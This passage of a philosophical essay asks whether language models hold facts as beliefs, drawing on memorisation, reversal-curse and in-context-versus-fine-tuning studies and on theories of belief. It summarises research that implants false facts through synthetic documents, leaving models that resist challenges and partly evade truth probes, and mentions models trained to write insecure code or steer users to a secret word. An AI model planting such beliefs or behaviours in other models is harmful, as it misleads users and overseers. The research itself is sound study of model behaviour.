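The number of weights in a model limits how many separate facts it could hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights, on random data. Random data contains no rules to learn, so a model can reproduce it only by memorising it. The models memorised at most about 3.6 bits per weight, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

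Other estimates are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per weight when a model saw each invented fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times, according to the summary in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026). *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8 bits per weight for random labels. The estimates therefore differ by a factor of more than four, and depend on the training and on what the model has to memorise.

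Picking one city out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A fact like the Eiffel Tower's location would then use the capacity of about 3 to 13 weights, but it can be spread over many more. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the outgoing weights of a feed-forward layer form a 768 by 3,072 matrix, so a single rank-one piece can cover 2.4 million weights, all of which also belong to other pieces. The number of bits per weight is an average over the whole model, and we can't read a share of the tower's location off any single weight.

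A model's capacity is limited, so it cannot memorise everything. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights. Morris and colleagues observed that models memorise until they reach capacity and then begin to generalise. A rule that covers many cases takes up less room than a list of them, so limited capacity favours learning rules where possible. Arbitrary facts, such as which city has which tower, usually follow no rule that would save space.

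### A record or a rule

In a database, a record pairs two items, such as a landmark and a city, and a program can use the pair in many ways. Several findings make facts in weights look like such records. The subject selects what the layer adds to the activations, editing methods can change one association with modest effects on related ones, and swapping what two parts of the weights add swaps two completions. After the middle layers, the activations for "Space Needle" seem to carry information about Seattle that later layers use. If so, the model has a token for the city in the philosophers' sense.

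The pairing has no such token. Nothing in the feed-forward layer takes "the Space Needle is in Seattle" as its input. The association consists of certain weights producing one pattern in response to another, much as the circuit version of CHESS has its rule about the queen in the wire between two parts. Meng and colleagues needed two separate edits to change a fact in both directions, and suppressing the link from Tiger Woods to golf left the link from golf to Tiger Woods intact. We would expect this of an executed rule with the subject as its condition and the city as its result.

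Bushnaq and colleagues found something that looks even more like a rule. Given an opening angle bracket and two letters separated by a comma, their model predicted a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. When they removed two pieces from the last two layers, the probability fell to 0.046, and the model favoured other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. The two pieces seem to determine which kind of bracket the model closes, and they do so even in text it has never seen, which would be impossible if they only stored memorised sentences.

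One-way access does not prove that something is a rule, since a printed telephone directory is a set of records even though it is hard to find a name in it from a number. Evidence that a model can use a fact it learned in one form for purposes its training never covered would count against the rule interpretation. Editing experiments are poorly suited to finding such evidence because they test facts that researchers inserted, and the model had no chance to learn how those facts connect with the rest of what it has learned.

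## Training experiments on which learned information can be used in reasoning

Researchers can also teach a model a fact by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on ordinary sentences, and then ask it questions that those sentences do not answer directly. This can distinguish an executed rule from a represented premise, because an executed rule applies only when its condition is met. For example, the repairer's rule (R) applies only when an appliance won't start, but someone who holds the belief (B) can also use it in other inferences.

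Suppose a model reads in training that Uriah Hawthorne composed the fictitious piece *Abyssal Melodies*. If training has given it only a rule that produces the piece from the name, the model will answer "What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?" but fail on "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" If it can use the fact as a premise, it will answer both. It will also combine the fact with others, so if it learns that Hawthorne was born in Leeds, it will infer that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* was born there.

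Neither result is conclusive on its own. A record can allow access in only one direction, as a telephone directory does, and a model might answer both questions using two separate rules because its training text covered both. Researchers therefore use invented people and nonsense words so that they know what the model has read about them.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with up to 175 billion weights. They used another model to invent celebrities, each with a description such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training documents always put the name first for 30 celebrities and the description first for another 30. For 30 more, separate documents gave both orders, which might have taught GPT-3 that such statements can be reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings in each order used,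 for a total of 3,600 documents.

The table gives the percentage of the largest model's answers that were correct. For the last column, the researchers put the statement in the prompt instead of training the model on it.

| Order of the statement | Question in the same order | Question in reverse | Reverse, statement in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

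A model can have learned an answer without ranking it first, so Berglund and colleagues also checked the probabilities. Given a description, the trained models gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. This held for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each.

Yet the forward direction contains the answer. Suppose that a model gives a description a probability of 0.5 after the right name and 0.001 after each of 29 other names, and that all 30 names are equally likely. By Bayes' theorem,

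P(right name | description) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 29 × 0.001) = 0.5 / 0.529 ≈ 0.95

So anyone can find the right name by giving the model the 30 names one at a time, as a reader can by going through the directory entry by entry. The model contains the information but cannot use it when starting from the description.

In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained some models on rules of the form "Answer this question with this answer" and others on rules of the form "Answer with this answer when you see this question". The models also saw most of the questions with their answers, and were tested on the rest. Models trained on the question-first sentences answered correctly more than 80% of the time, and those trained on the answer-first sentences less than 7% of the time, which was probably chance. Both kinds of sentence state the same rule, so a model can read a rule many times in training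 and still neither follow it nor be able to consult it.

The evidence from real facts is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. It correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, but models without such training showed the same gap.

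Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation. These models learn by predicting each word from the words before it, so a sentence that starts with Hawthorne's name trains the model to go from the name to the piece, but not from the piece to the name. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this with controlled data, and concludes that word order causes the failure and that models do understand inverse relations. A fair test also has to ask for the right inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", so a model that always swapped the two would also make mistakes.

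### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared giving a model information in its prompt with fine-tuning the model on it. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt (only a sample of them, for the largest set), then tested it with multiple-choice questions.

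The model answered reversed questions about the invented celebrities almost perfectly when it had the documents in its prompt, but got almost none right after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model preferred names it had seen as answers in training, whatever the question. A set of executed rules would fail in the same way, because the question would trigger the nearest rule, which would produce its usual output.

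Lampinen and colleagues also tested inferences from two premises. A training example might state that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and the question would ask how troff and yomp are related. Fine-tuning did better than chance, but much worse than putting the information in the prompt. They suspect that the fine-tuned model sometimes succeeded by association, because seeing "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" could make "All X include Z" more likely without any reasoning. Association gives wrong answers for most kinds of syllogism.

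The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 real categories, such as kinds of animal, and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. A model fine-tuned on articles about this hierarchy did better than chance on reversals. They suggest that other facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. If it has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the wings may lead it back to birds. This is an exception to the reversal curse, though the model may have reached the answer by association, without using the original fact as a premise. Prompts still worked better overall, but helped little when the only fact training gave about a category was its parent category.

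Lampinen and colleagues then had a model write out reversals and other consequences of the training documents, and added these to the training set. In many cases, fine-tuning on the larger set worked as well as or better than putting the documents in the prompt. This result is useful to engineers but is weaker evidence about representation, because the model had been trained on the inferences themselves.

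The main results of this comparison come from one model, and in a smaller version of it, fine-tuning beat the prompt on some questions. The model also did much worse at reversing facts in its prompt when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words.

### Reversals in 2026

The failure persisted in 2026, at least in small models. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that Gemma-3, a Google model with four billion weights, still answered close to 0% of reversals correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported near-zero accuracy for a model with a billion weights. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), still lists the reversal curse. Neither experiment shows whether the largest models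 of 2026 fail in this way. Those models have read most well-known facts in both orders, which would hide the failure, so a test would again need invented facts.

Several changes to training reduce the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once backwards with names kept intact. Ma and colleagues raised their small model's score to 50% by changing the training data, and they argue from this that the failure is not an inherent limit of models that predict the next word.

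A model that answers in both directions might have learned one fact that it can use either way, or it might have learned a second association. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested which, using two training methods that hide some words and make the model fill them in, so that it sometimes has to recover the name that came first in the sentence from the rest. On facts about invented celebrities, reversal accuracy was 86.4% with one method and 45.0% with the other. When training never hid the name that came first, accuracy fell to 0% with both methods. So the models could reverse a fact only if training had made them predict the first of the two names from the second.

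Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared activations inside the models. If a fact and its reverse shared one record, their activations should be closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts, or some regular shift should lead from one to the other. The researchers found neither. In Gemma, a classifier trained on the differences between activations could not distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a fact paired with an unrelated one. They conclude that the model stores the two as separate entries. This resembles the separate Eiffel Tower network, whose answers agree although they have no common cause.

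The evidence for this conclusion is indirect. Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the activations just before the model gave its answer. That answer is a different name in each direction, so the activations would be some distance apart even if both answers came from one record. The researchers also note that their classifier could detect only simple, linear relations.

### Regularities scattered over many examples

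Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found cases where a model could use learned information in a form other than the one in which it had learned it. They trained GPT-3.5 to give distances between known cities and an unknown place called "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as about 16,900 kilometres, which is true of every point on a large circle. A second distance would leave two possible points, and a third only one. The city was Paris, but no single document identified it, and none mentioned a city within 2,000 kilometres of it.

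Treutlein and colleagues asked the trained models to name the hidden city, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. The models gave the right name 56% of the time on average, across five cities and ten training runs. They could also answer questions that needed a further step, such as what people commonly eat in the city. When the wrong options were foods from neighbouring countries, the models gave the right food an average probability of 57%.

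In another task, the models saw only inputs and outputs of simple functions with meaningless names. Afterwards they could often write the function's definition, such as dividing by 3 and rounding down. They could also work out an input from an output, although they had only been trained to predict outputs from inputs. In a third task, they learned the bias of a coin from single flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so the models must have combined many examples. The probabilities they gave were enough to classify 22 of 24 trained GPT-3.5 models correctly.

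These results are hard to explain with a rule that fires only on its own trigger, because the models were trained on distances but answered questions about food. But a model could do this without explicitly representing that City 50337 is Paris. Training may have adjusted the weights so that the label "City 50337" produces much the same activations as "Paris". The model would then do with the label what it already does with "Paris", including naming the country and the food. It would explicitly represent Paris when it processed the label, but the link between the label and Paris would be a rule it executes.

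This would also explain why reversals fail for invented celebrities. "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" are both new to the model, so linking one to the other gives it no existing connections to use. Treutlein and colleagues make a similar suggestion about inverting functions. Their functions were simple ones that the model could already invert before training, whereas the reversal curse concerns arbitrary pairings of new names.

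The ability was unreliable. The models struggled with more complicated functions, and when the training examples mixed two unnamed functions, they did poorly, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning worked better than putting the examples in the prompt, the opposite of what Lampinen and colleagues found, but the tasks were very different. Treutlein and colleagues chose theirs to demonstrate learning from scattered examples, and they put at most 200 examples in the prompt but trained on about 5,000 for each city. Prompts are good at making a stated fact usable, but a model given a few hundred noisy measurements in a prompt has to find the pattern in a single pass.

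### Descriptions of trained habits

A model can also learn a habit from examples and then describe it. According to Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Jan Betley and colleagues showed earlier that year that fine-tuned models could do this without being trained to describe themselves. In one setting, researchers train a model to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller certain one. They then tell it that it has been trained to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and ask which way. In other settings, the model learns to write insecure code, or to steer a conversation until the other person says a secret word.

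Such a model can state its own rule, whereas CHESS could not say that it brings its queen out early. But a correct report may be just another learned response, so it may not show that the model represents the rule. Bozoukov and colleagues found that little is needed to produce such a report. They repeated the three settings with two secret words and measured the proportion of answers that described the habit correctly.

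| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger change in every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-one change in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| One fixed vector added to activations | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The rank-one change has the same form as the rank-one edits to facts. The last row involves no change to the weights; adding the same vector to the activations for every question made the model describe the habit about as often.

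A fixed vector acts more like a constant push in one direction, so it cannot contain a rule with a condition, such as "when offered two lotteries, choose the riskier one". If it pushes the model towards the idea of risk in general, the model will answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety, and will rate itself as risk-seeking, but neither answer requires a representation of its own choices. If the push also makes the model choose the riskier lottery, the habit and the report have a common cause, as Davies requires for tacit knowledge. The report is accurate because of this common cause, and the model need not have used a record of how it behaves.

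Asking the model which lottery a cautious friend would choose could separate these possibilities. A general push towards risk should make the model predict a risky choice for the friend too, while a model that represented the habit as its own should still predict a cautious one. Bozoukov and colleagues found that vectors from different settings pointed in almost unrelated directions and hardly worked when swapped between settings. They suggest that the models may be adopting a persona for each context rather than having a single sense of themselves.

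Other evidence suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour, and these models did so better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is stronger evidence than a correct self-description, because another model with the same examples could not match it. It still does not show that a model represents its rules, since the model may predict its answer by running part of the process that would produce it.

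### Facts implanted by thousands of documents

The celebrity experiments taught each fact in a few dozen short sentences. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught false facts with much more varied text. For each fact, a language model described in detail a world where the fact was true, then wrote tens of thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 of these documents and as many ordinary web pages could make it say, for example, that cakes bake at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot.

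Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the model used the false fact when nobody mentioned it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on documents usually gave answers that fitted the false fact, as did models told it in a persuasive prompt. An up-to-date method of editing weights directly did much worse, often implanting one consequence of the fact rather than a coherent version of the whole fact.

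A fact in the weights can enter many inferences if the model learns it from enough varied text. Slocum and colleagues found that the diversity of the documents mattered a great deal. But the accounts that guided the writing of the documents spelled out supporting reasons and some implications of each fact, so the model may have read some of the consequences it was later tested on. If an inference appears in the training text, the model may not need to reason to reach it later, as with the extra sentences in the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues. This explanation is less plausible for tests that were further removed from the documents. The documents looked nothing like the requests for code used in some tests, and a model trained to believe that gravity falls with the cube of distance changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

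Slocum and colleagues also challenged the implanted facts by telling models that they had just been trained on something false and by having a second model argue with them over four turns. Models that held a fact only because of a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes argued for it. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were less robust. The model that used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems could also identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. The information therefore guided the model in some tasks but was absent or overruled in others.

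*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes combining the two methods. Researchers trained a model on documents that assumed a fact stated in the prompt, to teach it to treat such statements as true. This worked better than a plain prompt, but the model still abandoned the fact when someone challenged it over several turns. Models thus combine a fact in the prompt with other facts more easily than one trained into the weights, but they also drop it more easily.

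Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers trained on activations to tell true statements from false ones. The probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true and the original truths as false. In a more demanding test, a probe trained on a smaller model to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths detected most of the falsehoods. It missed the most plausible ones: every invented event from after the model's training data ended, and three of five from before. The activations therefore carry some information about whether a statement is true, but a linear probe cannot distinguish plausible implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues caution that a difference in activations need not mean disbelief, since the synthetic documents had other unusual features, such as more words expressing surprise.

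### States a model can put into words

Probes look for content that the researcher has chosen, whereas a newer method, the Jacobian lens, starts from what the model can express. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic present it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens measures how each activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, to find concepts that the activations are "poised to verbalize", a phrase quoted by Bownds (2026) in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*

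The method uses a pattern's average effect across contexts to pick out patterns whose effect on words is stable. Suppose a pattern raises the probability of the word "Paris" by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in three contexts. Its average effect is 0.4, and it is reasonable to say that the pattern represents something related to Paris. A pattern with effects of 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1 also changes the word's probability a great deal, but its average effect is zero because its effects vary with context and cancel out.

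Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought in people. In this theory, a person can report, hold in mind and reason with a small set of contents, but has no access to most processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of the circuits that adjust a reader's posture without the reader having access to them. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), place the reportable patterns in a band of the model's middle layers. Their commentary draws on discussions with one of the researchers while the work was still changing.

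If the comparison holds, the distinction between premises and executed rules corresponds to a physical difference inside a large model. The reportable patterns would be representations that the model can use for many purposes, and much of the rest would be processing that it carries out but cannot access. Whether these patterns are also conscious is a separate question that doesn't affect the account of inexplicit information.

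The lens finds contents by their effect on words, so it will miss an explicit representation that the model uses for something else, such as tracking the length of a line of text. It could still help with City 50337. If a pattern for Paris appeared when someone asked a trained model about the city's food, the model would be using an explicit representation of the city to answer. If the model answered correctly with no such pattern, the link from label to food would look more like an executed rule.

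### Reasoning in writing

Treutlein and colleagues did not let their models write out any reasoning before answering. This restriction makes their results informative because a model that writes out a fact stored only in its weights adds that fact to the text it is processing. The fact is then in the activations, where the model can use it as it would a fact in the prompt. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* observes that written reasoning makes the steps of an inference explicit, and that models are worse at combining facts without it.

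A model could get around the reversal curse by writing out intermediate steps. Asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, it could list the composers it has read about and write down what each one composed. When it reached Hawthorne, the forward rule would produce the title. The model would be doing the telephone directory search itself. A correct answer would show that the model can turn an executed rule into explicit text, but not whether the weights held the fact in a form that works in both directions.

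In an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the order of information in training examples affected how well a model learned. They invented a procedure that changes mathematical expressions, so that 35ˣ becomes *x*³⁵ and a sine becomes a made-up function called "meep". They trained a model on eight examples. It did better if each example named the types of function involved before giving the answer, but not if the same remark came after the answer. One explanation is that, although the remark contains the same information in either place, the model can use it to work out the answer only when it comes first.

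Writing out their reasoning did much less to make models revise what they had learned. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3, a model built to reason at length, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference to how often it kept the false facts. When the question was about baking temperature, the model recalled that 350°F is the usual advice, weighed the two figures and settled on the implanted one, 450°F. Models that committed to an answer early in their reasoning, true or false, rarely changed it.

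## Whether unrepresented information can justify ascribing beliefs

When Qwen3 compares two baking temperatures and chooses the one that researchers implanted, we naturally say that the model believes cakes bake at 450°F. The designer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks" it should get its queen out early was speaking the same way. Whether such remarks are literally true depends on what a belief is, which philosophers dispute.

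### What Cummins requires of a belief

Cummins gives three conditions for belief. The system must represent the content at run time, be able to use that representation as a premise in reasoning, and be able to check it against evidence and revise it. He calls these "the salient necessary conditions", so a system could meet all three and still lack something belief requires. Inexplicit information has no token in the system, so the system cannot reason from it or check it against evidence.

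He says that inexplicit information doesn't function like knowledge or belief, "even tacit knowledge or belief". Davies would disagree about some cases. For tacit knowledge, Davies requires a single cause of all the behaviour covered, and a chess program's instruction to bring out the queen could easily be such a cause.

The demand that beliefs be open to evidential assessment is strict. Cummins says that CHESS's representations of the board are open to such assessment only if CHESS is a learner. A program that never learns still updates its record of the board after each move, but it cannot check whether the record is mistaken. If updating does not count as evidential assessment, such a program has no beliefs, even about where its own queen is.

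Ordinary language seems to conflict with Cummins's view. We say that a chess program knows how to play chess, but nobody says that a rubber band knows how to stretch, so executing rules seems to be a kind of knowledge. Cummins accepts this way of speaking but reserves "procedural knowledge" for a system that has a rule in its memory, such as (R), the rule about checking the plug. This doesn't explain why we speak differently about the rubber band, unless the reason is simply that CHESS's rules work on representations. If so, we can say that CHESS knows how to play without saying that it knows its rules.

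Cummins denies that CHESS believes it should bring its queen out, but he thinks we are right to describe it in terms of information it does not represent, because what a system can do depends on the information it has, much of which is in its instructions and surroundings. He adds that a program can be a theory of a person. Suppose a psychologist thinks that children add 2 and 7 by starting at 7 and counting on two steps, and writes a program with the instruction START FROM THE LARGER NUMBER. If the program is slowest on the sums that take children longest, that is evidence that children execute the same rule. The rule works only because the order of the numbers makes no difference to the total, so the psychologist has attributed that information to the children, though a six-year-old may never have had the thought and may even deny it.

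### Stich's subdoxastic states

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, had already drawn a related distinction between beliefs and the psychological states that help produce them, which he called subdoxastic ("below belief"). One example comes from experiments by Bela Julesz, who showed people a grid of random black and white dots, with a separate copy for each eye. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The observers believed that some dots looked nearer but couldn't say why. Something in them must have registered the mismatch between the copies, yet it seems wrong to say they believed anything about it.

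Stich thinks two features explain this reluctance. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them when asked, whereas no question would lead Julesz's observers to report a mismatch between the images reaching their two eyes. Stich also calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous", because almost any belief can lead to almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule *r* belongs to English grammar, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that *r* belongs to English grammar, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if your brain merely uses *r* to understand sentences, you will not draw that conclusion, even though the information is in your head.

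Subdoxastic states differ from inexplicit information because they can be represented. The visual system may represent the mismatch between the eyes and use that representation, but the state is not a belief because so little of the mind can use it. Stich therefore shows that a system can meet Cummins's demand for a token without meeting his demand that the token be available for reasoning. Similarly, finding an activation pattern that means "Paris" in a neural network would not show that the network believes anything about Paris.

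The philosopher Gilbert Harman took the opposite view. He held that the visual system infers distance from cues such as overlap and texture, and that whatever serves as data in an inference is a belief, so even the stimulation of the retina would count. Stich agrees that perception may involve inference but rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in it. He argues that calling all these states beliefs would not remove the difference between states that feed one process and states that feed nearly all of them, so psychologists would just need a new word for the second kind.

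### Having a belief and being ready to form one

People believe many things they are not thinking about. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of his belief that Paris is the capital of France, which he has even when he is asleep. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, and call a judgement occurrent when it is currently active. But a readiness to agree with something is not always a belief. Someone who has never thought about the number 4,318 will say at once, if asked, that it is even, and it seems more accurate to say that this person has just worked it out than that they believed it all along.

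Stich has a subtler pair of examples. If you ask a woman who is thinking about something else for her mother's maiden name, the question brings to mind a belief she already had. In experiments by the psychologist E. H. Hess, men who saw two nearly identical photographs of a girl found her more attractive in the one retouched to enlarge her pupils, without knowing why. If asked about the pupils, some might have noticed the difference, but Stich thinks the question would have led them to form a new belief.

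The two cases differ in how the person could use the information without being asked about it. Storage does not explain the difference, because in both cases the information was already in the person's head. A woman who meets a stranger with her mother's maiden name may wonder whether they are related. If a man in Hess's experiment had noticed that the girl's earlobes were also larger in the second photograph, he would not have concluded that several of her features were larger, because the information about her pupils affected only how attractive he found her.

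The same test applies to a language model. If its information about where a building stands has no effect until someone asks for the location, the model is more like Hess's subjects. Information in a transformer flows only from earlier words to later ones (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). So when the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", its activations at "Needle" cannot depend on the words that ask for a location. Tracing experiments by Meng and colleagues suggested that the middle layers add the city at "Needle", so mentioning the building may be enough for the model to retrieve the city.

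That makes the location more like the maiden name, though early retrieval alone does not show that the model can use the information widely. Slocum and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a model to accept a false baking temperature, and it usually relied on that figure in other tasks without anyone asking how hot an oven should be.

### Belief without an inner item

Dennett rejects the view that beliefs are discrete internal states, which he once wrote had been his "chief stalking horse" (quoted in Chandler). Under his intentional systems theory, ascribing a belief to a system only has to reliably predict what the system does.

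A good argument for this view is that people have always ascribed beliefs to one another successfully while knowing almost nothing about brains. Herrmann and Levinstein concede this, even though they look for inner representations in language models. If beliefs had to be inner tokens, every belief ascription before modern neuroscience would have been a guess about brain anatomy.

Dennett can also argue that his account captures something that a list of inner items leaves out. Chandler recounts Dennett's example of four people whose explicit information differs but in each case implies that there has been a murder in Trafalgar Square. All four would say yes if asked whether there had been one. Chandler objects that each of them can derive the answer, so the example only shows that beliefs can be dispositional. The chess programs support Dennett's point better. One program might bring its queen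 out early because of a flawed scoring routine, another because of an explicit instruction, and a third because of habits it picked up from grandmasters' games. An opponent does well to treat all three alike, by assuming of each that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". Dennett also denies that a well-designed system has to reason its way to sensible behaviour, because if it "is wired up rationally, it doesn't need to do any further thinking".

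The difficulty is that two systems can behave alike now but respond differently to retraining or damage, as the two Eiffel Tower networks do. According to Chalmers, approaches based only on behaviour have gradually lost favour to ones like David Lewis's, which let an interpreter use every physical fact about the system. Dennett could reply that a system's response to retraining is also behaviour to predict. But then the choice between two belief ascriptions may depend on facts that nobody could learn by watching the system do its work.

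On Schwitzgebel's dispositional account, to believe something is to have a sufficiently wide range of the dispositions that go with it, in what one says, does and infers, so one successful prediction is not enough to ascribe a belief. The account needs no theory of how the brain stores information, and it works well for people who have only some of these dispositions. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, describes someone who sincerely argues against racism but behaves in ways that a racist belief would best explain. Schwitzgebel can say that this person is in between believing and not believing, without supposing that they store two opposite beliefs separately. His account does less to explain why the dispositions usually occur together, which a single inner cause would explain.

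Others ascribe beliefs relative to a purpose. Someone fooled by a shaded picture may know that the light comes from below and still see the shapes as if it came from above. Drayson says a philosopher can attribute the assumption about light to the visual system alone, or say that the person believes it for the purpose of seeing but not for other purposes. The second option suits language models well. We could say that GPT-4 has the information that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother for the purpose of naming his mother but not for naming her son. But as the purposes get narrower, the ascription turns into a list of what the system does in each situation and predicts less about new ones. The philosopher Gareth Evans also held that someone who cannot see the connection between two thoughts that share a concept doesn't really grasp either of them.

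### Beliefs from functions

Chandler defines belief in terms of the function of behaviour. Suppose a creature has a trait whose function is to bring about some result, and the trait works only in certain circumstances. If nothing else in the creature has the function of triggering the trait only when those circumstances hold, Chandler says the creature tacitly believes that they hold and tacitly wants the result. If something does have that function, and is in the state that triggers the trait, the belief is explicit.

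By this definition, people tacitly believe that light comes from above if their way of seeing shaded shapes works only in such light and nothing in them first checks where the light comes from. Planets have no tacit beliefs about Kepler's laws, because orbiting is not their function. Under Robert Hadley's rival definition, a system implicitly represents whatever we can derive from its structure and the laws of science. Chandler points out that the tyre marks on an animal killed on a road would then implicitly represent the make of the tyre. Chandler's definition avoids this problem.

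Fodor asked how a belief with no token could explain anything. Chandler answers that a function explains *why* a creature behaves as it does, whereas inner causes explain how. He also argues that even explicit beliefs are not inner states. If an animal sinks whenever its pouch is full of lead, the lead is responsible for the animal's tendency to sink but is not itself that tendency. Similarly, an inner state can be responsible for a creature's having a belief without being the belief.

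Chandler's definition is too broad in one respect. Seeing shapes also depends on a supply of oxygen to the eyes, which the visual system does not test for, so the definition seems to give everyone a tacit belief about oxygen from the moment they first open their eyes. The definition needs to distinguish the circumstances a trait is *adapted* to from those it merely needs, and it does not.

### Three cases

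These accounts are easier to compare on the same examples. In the first, CHESS brings its queen out early because its scoring routine rejects the opening moves of its lesser pieces, and the belief in question is that the queen should come out early. In the second, a delivery robot follows the directions to Cummins's house, starting from (0, 0) and heading north, and the belief is that he lives at (3, 3). In the third, a large language model trained on thousands of documents that mention the Eiffel Tower answers "Paris" when asked where the tower is, and the belief is that the tower is in Paris. The verdicts below come from applying each account to these cases, most of which the philosophers themselves did not discuss.

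| Account | Early queen | Directions | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins | no | no | not for the weights alone |
| Stich | no | no | yes on inference, unclear on awareness |
| Dennett | yes, where it predicts well | only from the usual start | yes |
| Schwitzgebel | no, or barely | no | mostly yes |
| Chandler | a desire, if it has that function | yes, roughly | depends on what training was for |

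CHESS's behaviour meets Dennett's test for belief, since an opponent who expects the queen to come out early can prepare to chase it. It would fail the test if the queen came out only because strong opponents forced it, since the belief would wrongly predict the same move against a passive opponent. Schwitzgebel's account requires much more than an early queen move. A person who thought the queen should come out early would clear a path for it, recommend the idea to beginners and perhaps give it up after a run of defeats. CHESS does none of this, so Dennett and Schwitzgebel disagree here about how wide a pattern must be to justify ascribing a belief.

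Chandler's definition of belief unexpectedly implies that CHESS tacitly believes the opening is over, because the program's scoring works well only after the opening and nothing in the program checks whether the opening is over. That belief is false when the queen comes out. This is close to Cummins's remark that the program assumes, much too early, that its other moves are not aggressive enough. Chandler and Cummins largely agree about what information the program has, but disagree about whether to call it a belief.

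The robot is a harder case for Dennett. If it started from (1, 0) instead, it would stop at (4, 3), whereas an agent that wanted to visit Cummins and believed he lived at (3, 3) would still go to (3, 3). Ascribing that belief and desire to the robot predicts its behaviour from only one starting point, but "it follows these directions" predicts it from all of them. Chandler's account counts the robot as a believer because the directions have the function of getting it to the house, which they do only if the route ends there. But the robot's success depends on the house, the starting point and the street plan together, so its tacit belief is "this route leads to the house", which doesn't include a particular address. That belief would be false if the town added a street, and Chandler would say so even if the robot had never left its shed.

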